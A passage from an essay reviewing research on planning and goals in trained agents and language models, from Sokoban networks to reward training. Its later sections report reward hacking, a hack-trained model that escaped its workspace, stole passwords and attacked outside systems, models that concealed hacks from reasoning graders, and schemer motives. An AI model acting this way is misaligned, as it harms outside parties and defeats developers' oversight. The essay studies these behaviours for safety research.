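The network revised plans that would not have worked. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box, then switched to a longer route. In others, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so they show that the network can revise its plans but not how often it does.

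In a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. As the ticks went by, the plan the probes read from the network predicted its later behaviour better. During training, the network began to benefit from such "thinking steps" at about the time the probes could read its plans reliably.

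The best behavioural test used levels with a trap. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps at ten squares and three at fourteen. A search that works back from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor, but there is no obvious reason why a fixed reaction to the board would.

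### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To check that the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it by adding a probe's weights to the activations for a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

Adding the weights for "never" to a square, for example, pushes the network towards a plan that avoids it. The researchers used 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

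Changes to the final layer succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time for the player's path and 80.6 per cent for the box's route. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time. The box's route was harder to change in the first layer, where changes succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time with the real weights and 31.5 per cent with random ones. In Bush and colleagues' examples, arrows on squares they had not changed also shifted to fit the longer route, so the change seems to have altered the whole plan and not just the next move.

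AI systems have since repeated part of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents the trained network and asked them whether it formed plans. The teams had no access to the internet or the original results, and they recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They were better at reading the network's plans than at changing them, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

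### The search in the weights

A study of the network's weights supports the two-way search more directly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had earlier examined a separately trained network of the same design and found a plan that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. It also reported that the player sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks before it had to commit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how this network builds its plans.

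Each channel in the network is a grid with one activation per square, and many channels have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". The researchers identified 59 channels that hold the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from one step to the next, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

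A plan begins when weights that detect boxes and targets add short route segments next to the boxes and targets they detect. Other weights extend each segment, usually in a straight line, and turn it when the way ahead is blocked. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it so another can replace it. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. This is a form of arbitration between two ways of reaching one goal, and it requires no competing drives.

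The weights that lengthen routes encode where each move leads, so they form part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to predict the board's future layout. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, which helped longer routes persist, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 board. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same main mechanisms.

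Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs its own search. They add that its internal objective differs slightly from its reward. Training penalised every step, but the activations along a route don't get weaker as the route gets longer. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but the objective is harder to isolate because the same weights that start and extend the routes also encode the preference for linking boxes to targets.

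Both teams mainly studied networks that run the same weights repeatedly, the only kind in which Vendrov expected recursion to favour search. Bush and colleagues also trained a network that passes its input once through 24 blocks of layers, each with its own weights. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the player up to about the sixteenth. It had a successful plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels they illustrate. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a network can learn to plan without reusing its weights. Bush and colleagues also found early signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

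### A mouse drawn to a chosen square

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to redirect a trained network without further training. The network moved a mouse through mazes, and Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. The single reward had produced two goals, and features of the maze influenced which one the mouse pursued.

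Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at a middle stage of the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the mouse's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

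They then chose a square and raised the matching activation in one channel. Changing this single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, often drew the mouse towards the square. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of each correct move on the direct path to the square:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th move. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this came to 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers are not success rates. For a square ten moves away, a score of 0.695 means that the mouse has about a 3 per cent chance of making all ten moves without an error, though it might still arrive after a detour.

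Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The team's blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that the single edit worked reliably for squares in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

The mouse's behaviour looks more like attraction to the cheese than planning. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the length of the path. Only the path would matter to a planner, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The mouse did find its way around walls, but these experiments don't reveal a route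 planned in advance like the ones in Sokoban.

It is also doubtful that the edit gave the network a new goal. The channels may only encode where the cheese is, in which case raising an activation would make the network represent cheese where there is none. The mouse would then be pursuing its old goal in the wrong place.

### One reward, several preferences

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recounts a later maze experiment in which agents that had learned to reach a yellow diamond had to choose between a red diamond and a yellow line. They tended to go to the line. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the reward was the same whichever one the agents pursued.

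Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied 108 agents that had learned to reach one object, or one object and then another. They tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs. If its preferences were coherent, a single score for each object should predict its choices, with

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B))).

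If one object scores one point higher than another, the agent should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents generally preferred objects that resembled their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on two goals in turn still tended to choose objects with features of the earlier one.

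A single reward can therefore lead an agent to rank many possible goals, including ones it has never encountered. But the agents ranked goals by their resemblance to past ones, and they had no input for specifying a new goal. Brown and Young had to train an agent for another 3 million steps to give it its second goal.

### Varied levels and varied ends

The Sokoban network was trained on a huge variety of levels, but success meant the same thing in all of them. In terms of a planner P(s, g), training varied the situation s and kept the goal g fixed. Varying s makes planning useful, but it creates no pressure for the network to develop an input for g, because a planner with its goal built in could still become excellent at new layouts.

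Within the game, the planner is quite flexible. It can link different boxes to different targets, and it formed plans for levels with five or six boxes and for boards without a player. When Bush and colleagues blocked its route with a wall, it found a new one, though it sometimes missed a shorter route when they removed a wall. As expected from the argument from subproblems, the same machinery handles each of the smaller tasks that make up a level, but all of these tasks involve getting a box to a target.

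Placing the targets in a row would make the network arrange boxes in a row, but its goal would still be to get every box onto a target. No arrangement of targets would make it keep boxes off them or use the boxes to wall in the player. The interventions don't show flexibility about the goal either, since they changed the route but still required every box to reach a target. Bush and colleagues say the network learned a planning algorithm specific to its domain.

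*Searching for Goals* notes that Sokoban doesn't allow a proper test of retargeting and looks for a more general planner in Craftax, a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for many different achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. Probes on the agent's activations could predict the next item it would gather or make, but probes given only the game state did about equally well. Adding the probes' weights to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

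Changing the agent's own weights worked better. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, a fuller account of the same study, describes 12 alternative rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows or only for making torches. A copy of the agent was trained on one of these rewards, and between 500 and 50,000 of the weights that had changed most were transferred to the original. The original then did as well as the copy on the new reward. Weights for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, overlapped considerably. When the agent received weights for two tasks at once, it mostly pursued both.

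In the study's interpretation, these weights are reflexes tied to particular goals, not settings for a shared planner. Its probes could have missed a goal stored in a more complicated form, and in Craftax the best next move is often obvious, which makes planning less useful. Still, the agent had many goals to pursue under one reward, and it seems to have learned to pursue them without a planner that could take any of them as input, so a variety of tasks may not be enough to produce such a planner.

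The Sokoban networks learned to plan from one fixed reward, so planning itself does not require competing drives. A goal-neutral planner might still require them. That possibility is consistent with everything found in these networks, because an agent with one goal could still develop a planner tied to that goal.

To test this view further, researchers could freeze a trained Sokoban network, add an input for a new goal such as lining boxes up against a wall, and train only that input's weights, as Driscoll and colleagues did with their memory tasks. If the network learned much faster than an untrained one with the same input, that would show its planner could be used for a goal it had never had. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a single game may contain too few kinds of goals for a more general planner to be useful. *Searching for Goals* suggests that agents built on language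 models may be easier to retarget, since the text they learn from describes almost every kind of goal.

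## Language models trained to predict the next token

A language model can write a complaint, a recipe or a proof on request, although the longest stage of its training has only one objective, the next-token loss. A model trained only in this stage is called a base model. Most models in everyday use have also been trained on rewards, so their behaviour alone can't show what next-token prediction produces.

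### What the loss measures

Text reaches the model as a series of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the text is "She ordered noodles." and the model gives "She" a probability of 0.1, "ordered" 0.02, "noodles" 0.25 and the full stop 0.5. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.91, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, about 2.07, is the loss. If an earlier sentence mentioned that she had skipped lunch, a model that took this into account might give "noodles" a probability of 0.5, which would lower that word's negative logarithm from 1.39 to 0.69.

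The loss ranks predictions by how much probability they gave to the actual text, whereas a thirsty animal's rewards rank states of the world. The loss is the same whether a model gives 0.9 to "collapsed" in a story where the bridge collapses or 0.9 to "held" in a story where it holds. The model also can't lower its loss by influencing events, because during training the next token comes from the existing text, whatever the model predicted.

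### Does prediction count as a goal?

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that next-token prediction was a language model's goal. Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He argued that an action can be right or wrong only relative to a goal, and that a language model has no such standard because it learns only what a person said in a given situation. Patel conceded that prediction is not a goal about the external world.

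About a week later Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, where the reward is higher the better the model predicted the token. One can rewrite the loss as a reward in this way, but an agent whose episodes end after a single prediction gains nothing by affecting what comes later, so it doesn't have the kind of goal Sutton has in mind. Patel also argued that later training on rewards turns the imitator into an agent with goals. Sutton had partly accepted this in the interview, where he said that a model working on a mathematical problem can have the goal of finding a proof.

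Both men were mainly discussing what the training loss measures, which may differ from what the trained network pursues. Animals, for instance, don't want the same thing that natural selection selects for. Similarly, training on a loss that doesn't rank states of the world could still produce a network that steers towards some of them, if doing so helps it predict.

Sutton also argues that language models lack a world model because they predict what a person would say, not what will happen. A 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues counts against a general version of this claim. They trained a network only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Othello is an easy case because the moves fully determine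 the board, whereas text only partly records the consequences of most real actions.

In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said he knew of no AI system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an occasional exception. Liu and colleagues' planners do this, using a search that engineers wrote. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at a new AI company, narrowed the claim to say that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

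### Many writers behind one loss

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they wrote it because they were hungry, ambitious, lonely or curious. In the interview that Willison excerpted, Karpathy calls the resulting models ghosts rather than animals. To imitate a writer well, a model may have to work out what the writer wants. If g stands for the writer's goal, the best prediction is

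P(next | text) = Σ P(g | text) × P(next | g, text),

where the sum runs over all the goals the writer might have.

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord, "The heating has been off since Tuesday, so". There is an 80 per cent chance that she wants a repair and a 20 per cent chance that she wants to end her lease. If the next word is "please" half the time when she wants a repair and a tenth of the time when she wants to leave, its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.42. Once "please" appears, the probability that she wants a repair rises to 0.40/0.42, about 95 per cent. A model whose predictions match this calculation will have a lower loss than one that ignores what writers want, even if it doesn't carry out the calculation explicitly.

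Two works from 2022, when most research still concerned base models such as GPT-3, developed this idea. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, although it never observes them directly. These inferred states then shape what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions shape their writing. Andreas thought the models of the time did this unreliably.

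The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the model from the characters it produces. On this view, a base model resembles the laws of physics, which govern chess players and falling stones but have no goals. One character in the model's text may pursue a goal with great skill, and the next may pursue the opposite. Janus proposed that a system whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, as competently as the system's own abilities allow.

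In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a small model only to predict the next character in records of human chess games. He could estimate the players' skill from its activations, and by adding a pattern associated with strong players he raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The model had therefore inferred the players' skill and used it to choose moves. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also inferred goals, since nearly all chess players want to win. Janus's claim that the predictor itself wants nothing is much harder to test, because any goal that appears in the output could belong to a character the model is simulating.

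If this picture is right, a base model doesn't have to arbitrate between goals the way animals do. Richman and colleagues' mice had to satisfy both hunger and thirst with one body. A base model only has to infer which goal fits the text in its context, and a goal it doesn't pursue doesn't become more urgent.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Inferring a goal is different from planning for it. Rhyming couplets are useful for studying planning because the first line restricts how the second can end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained on rewards as well as text. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity at the line break represented "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line.

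When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this activity, the model wrote, "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model ended its line with "green", although the word doesn't rhyme. The changes in the middle of the line are the best sign of planning, because a model that picked its rhyme only at the last moment would have written "His hunger was like a starving habit".

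Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that these were a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base versions and versions tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning usually includes training on rewards or on people's preferences between answers.

Maar and colleagues averaged each model's activations over lines that ended in one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally continued, "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote, "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

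To check whether the middle of a line led towards its rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in that word. With both rhyming words gone, every model still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. In lines written under the intervention, the models chose words with the new rhyme about as often as they chose words with the original rhyme in ordinary lines. The base models passed this test too, so next-token training can produce some planning without rewards. Tuned models generally scored higher. Some base models were trained on text written by tuned models, so they are not completely free of the influence of rewards.

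### How far ahead, and in which models?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model must represent a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write words that lead up to the later word, which they call backward planning. A model that represents "Austin" while completing "The capital of Texas" meets only the first condition, because it would write "is" next whatever the city was called.

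Hanna and Ameisen tested tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Qwen's developers had trained these mainly to imitate larger models that had learned from rewards. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model usually chose "an" when it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a". Some mid-sized models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog". When Hanna and Ameisen silenced the activity that represented the planned word, models that had succeeded did worse. When the researchers multiplied that activity by five, models that had failed did much better.

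The base versions were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", and the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" for a single dog. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each kind of model does best on tasks that resemble its training.

The models planned much less when writing couplets. The larger ones generally began the second line with little preparation. Near its end, activity that marked the approaching line break caused them to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the stored rhyme, the largest models switched to a new one about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach.

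This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, so it could find a rhyming word with little help from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed those clues, which made their test better at detecting slight preparation. Together, the results suggest that small models prepare slightly for a rhyme but seldom build a whole line around it.

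Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models store the rhyme of a couplet. In three families of models, they could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, with greater accuracy in larger models. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared up to 63 per cent of the time. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, this had almost no effect, and only changes to activity at the rhyming word itself altered the rhyme. The other models therefore stored information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there.

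Training on rewards doesn't explain why Gemma was different. Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme at the line break in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-32B, which did not use the line break in Ma and Rui's experiment, is available only in a version trained on rewards.

Planning thus tends to increase with model size, but models of similar size can plan differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training puts little pressure on a model to plan, since a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant". There would be more pressure to plan if the model had to continue from its own mistakes. All the open models in these studies are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

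### Finding a way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had trained with rewards to reason in writing before it answers. The model saw a text map of a square grid, from 7 to 15 squares wide, and chose one move at a time to reach a marked goal.

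The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model had not simply learned to favour particular directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it completed the subgoal of fetching the key and reached the goal in every run.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 75 per cent of squares correctly just before the model began its written reasoning, and about 60 per cent just afterwards. It placed the goal and the agent less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but often missed walls. A linear probe identified 39 per cent of squares correctly on grids where the best probe reached 76 per cent, so the model did not store the map in a simple form.

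Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent, but consecutive moves often repeat, which makes real sequences easier to predict than random ones. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better before reasoning than after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider map towards the next step.

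On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure is weaker evidence on open grids, where two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, and it fell to 37.4 per cent in mazes. Changing one layer's activations where the probes had read them did not change the model's moves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the map and plan in the form the probes found.

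The model also sometimes went after a key it had not been asked to collect and did not need. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

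### One planner or many skills?

A prompt looks from the outside like the goal g in P(s, g), because a user can change the goal with one sentence, without changing any weights. Inside the model, the prompt could set the target of a single planner or select one of many narrower skills. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, similarly contrasts a search that takes its target as an input with "a giant bag of heuristics".

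The best evidence for a shared planner in these experiments is the model's handling of the door in the grid study. It used the same weights and the same way of reasoning to work out that the key came first, then to pursue the key and the exit in turn. Sharing also occurs on a smaller scale. In one of the Gemma models, two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens, accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of changing the rhyme in four examples with different pairs of sounds. These heads can apparently carry any of several rhymes, so they are part of a small planner whose goal can be replaced.

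The strongest evidence for many narrower skills is that the same heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question, where a different head seemed important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that models planned ahead when writing "an accountant" but rarely when writing a couplet, and they describe these abilities as piecemeal. Fetching the useless key is also evidence for narrower skills, since a planner that took its goal only from the prompt would not need it.

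Within a single pass through the network, a prompt probably selects among many skills, some of which work for a range of similar goals. Written reasoning may combine these skills into something closer to a goal-neutral planner, because the goal stays in the text and the model can write down a subgoal and return to it later. Researchers could test for such a planner by disabling the components that a model needs for planning routes and checking whether it also becomes worse at planning meals or proofs while its factual knowledge stays intact. Driscoll and colleagues did something similar when they silenced groups of units in their multitask networks.

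Even a clearly shared planner in a base model would not settle whether competing drives are necessary. The model has no drives, but it learned from people who do, and it may have copied a way of planning that their drives helped to create. A cleaner experiment would train one network on the diaries of simulated agents with a single need and another on the diaries of simulated agents with several, in equally varied worlds. If both networks could then plan for a need that appeared in neither set of diaries, the planner would not depend on competing drives, either in the network or in the agents it learned from.

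## Language models after training on rewards

Training on rewards gives a language model a second possible source of goals, besides the people whose text it learned to predict.

### One number from many graders

A preference model is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. The formula is the same one Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects. An answer that scores two points higher should be preferred about 88 per cent of the time. Once trained, the model can score far more answers than people could read.

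Developers also write principles for how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and have another language model grade answers against them. When a task has a checkable result, a program can grade the answer, for example by running tests on the model's code. Developers build many such tasks, each with its own tools and grader, and call them environments.

However many graders contribute, each attempt at a task ends with one number, R. In a simple version of the method, the attempt changes the weights w by

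Δw = η(R − b)∇log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the attempt, b is the average reward for attempts at the same task, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇log p is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If four attempts earn 9, 7, 6 and 6, the average is 7. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely, and the second has no effect.

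*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Passing eight tests with a score of 1 earns the same reward as passing six with a score of 3, so the total doesn't show where the reward came from, as with scalarisation in the salty snack example. But the model also receives the task as input, so it can learn to behave one way when a program will test its code and another way when a reward model will judge its tone.

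### Graders compared with drives

Eating a meal makes the next meal less rewarding, but solving a thousand coding problems doesn't lower a language model's reward for solving another. Once every attempt at a task succeeds, the reward R equals the baseline b, and the task stops changing the weights. This resembles satiation, but the tendency that the task produced stays at full strength, whereas a mouse that has drunk enough stops choosing water.

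An animal's hunger also persists as it moves from place to place. A code grader scores a model only when it writes code, and the motives this produces may also be limited to coding. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that cared about cheating its graders in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Written principles are more like hunger in this respect, because developers can apply the same document to every kind of task.

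Most graders never compete at the same moment, as an animal's drives do. A mouse that eats has to put off drinking, but a model working on a proof isn't missing a chance to be polite in another conversation. The graders share one set of weights, though, so training for one task can make the model worse at another. Graders compete directly only when developers add together several scores for the same attempt. For example, a model may then have to choose between passing a faulty test and telling the user that the test is wrong.

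Karpathy pointed out that failing at one kind of task can kill an animal but not a language model. The closest equivalent is when developers test a model and decide not to release it. This happens outside the reward calculation, and the discarded network can't learn from it. Mallen and Shlegeris count it as a separate selection pressure because developers will change the training and try again.

### Gaming the grader

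A model can sometimes raise its score without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a separate test with a similar result. Misaligned behaviour increased when models began to hack, but not in models that never learned to. The increase almost disappeared when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Hacking alone was therefore not enough to spread misbehaviour, and its effect seems to have depended on whether the model had been told that hacking was allowed. Training a model on invented documents to believe that hacking was compatible with good behaviour worked less well. The model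 maintained this belief even in debate, but the belief did not protect it from the wider effects of hacking.

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic later tried this on a much larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a large Claude model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. They then tested it in simulations of recent incidents in which AI models had attacked outside systems. Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted workspace, stole passwords and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target seemed real, then attacked it.

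The model's written reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader. In tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaviour would not earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking helped cause the real incidents, though a simulation can show only that this is plausible.

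Hacker-Opus also provides evidence about planning. Finding a password and using it to reach another machine takes several steps, and the abilities involved are also useful for honest programming. The training seems to have directed these abilities toward a new goal, getting a high grade, which the model pursued in situations quite unlike an ordinary coding task. A planner that accepts many goals would be expected to behave this way, but the experiment did not identify such a planner inside the network.

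Developers have found milder forms of the problem in their regular models. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes a small training run, unconnected to any released model, in which the reward accidentally penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. This extra source of reward made the model mention its hacking less without making it more honest. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention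 grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

In a September 2026 assessment of its own models' attacks on outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release tests. It said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

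### Reward-seekers, schemers and mixtures

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model offers a general way to predict which motives reward training will strengthen. A motive gains influence over a model's behaviour if the actions it leads to cause training to reinforce that motive. For example, if a coding task has ten tests and one is faulty, a model motivated only to write correct code passes nine, so training favours any motive that leads a model to pass all ten.

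A reward-seeker passes the faulty test because it wants a high score. A schemer passes it so that training will leave it with influence once it is in use, which it can then use to pursue a longer-term goal, such as more paperclips in the distant future. A third kind of model has a mixture of motives, perhaps to pass tests and to please the reward model, which together happen to earn the highest reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a kludge, and it is the closest of the three to an animal with many drives. Like the shards in Pope and Turner's theory, its motives can be active in only some situations.

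There is good reason to doubt that a kludge of specialised motives would last. In an unfamiliar environment, a model may have no suitable motive but still know which actions would earn reward. Training will then strengthen whatever leads it to use that knowledge, such as a general desire for reward. This resembles Wentworth's argument that varied problems favour general machinery, except that it concerns goals. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one motive for each could be enough. Specialised motives may also be faster, because the model doesn't have to work out how each action leads to reward.

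Schemers have a different advantage because a huge number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to do well in training. A commenter objected that counting possible goals means little without knowing which ones a neural network is likely to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to find the motives that earn the most reward. Many current models finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward, so much of their behaviour still comes from the text they learned to predict.

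The three kinds of model could behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. Developers could tell them apart by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that developers would then try to remove its tendency to seek reward. A schemer would have reason to refuse, because accepting could prevent its release.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a desire to do well in training and tests. Hacker-Opus fits this description, although its training offered unusually many chances to cheat. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could be used to test some of these arguments.

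In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen compares AI motives with human ones. Selection favoured curiosity and the wish for status in at least some of our ancestors, and people with more of either now lead noticeably different lives. But much of human motivation comes from culture, and people can change their aims by reflecting on them. The behavioural selection model mostly leaves out both influences, and Mallen thinks reflection might matter most for AI.

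### Do the preferences fit together?

A model with several motives could still have one consistent ranking of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit

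P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and the largest did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer they valued most more than 60 per cent of the time.

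Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in their training text. If so, reward training is not the main source of the preferences they share.

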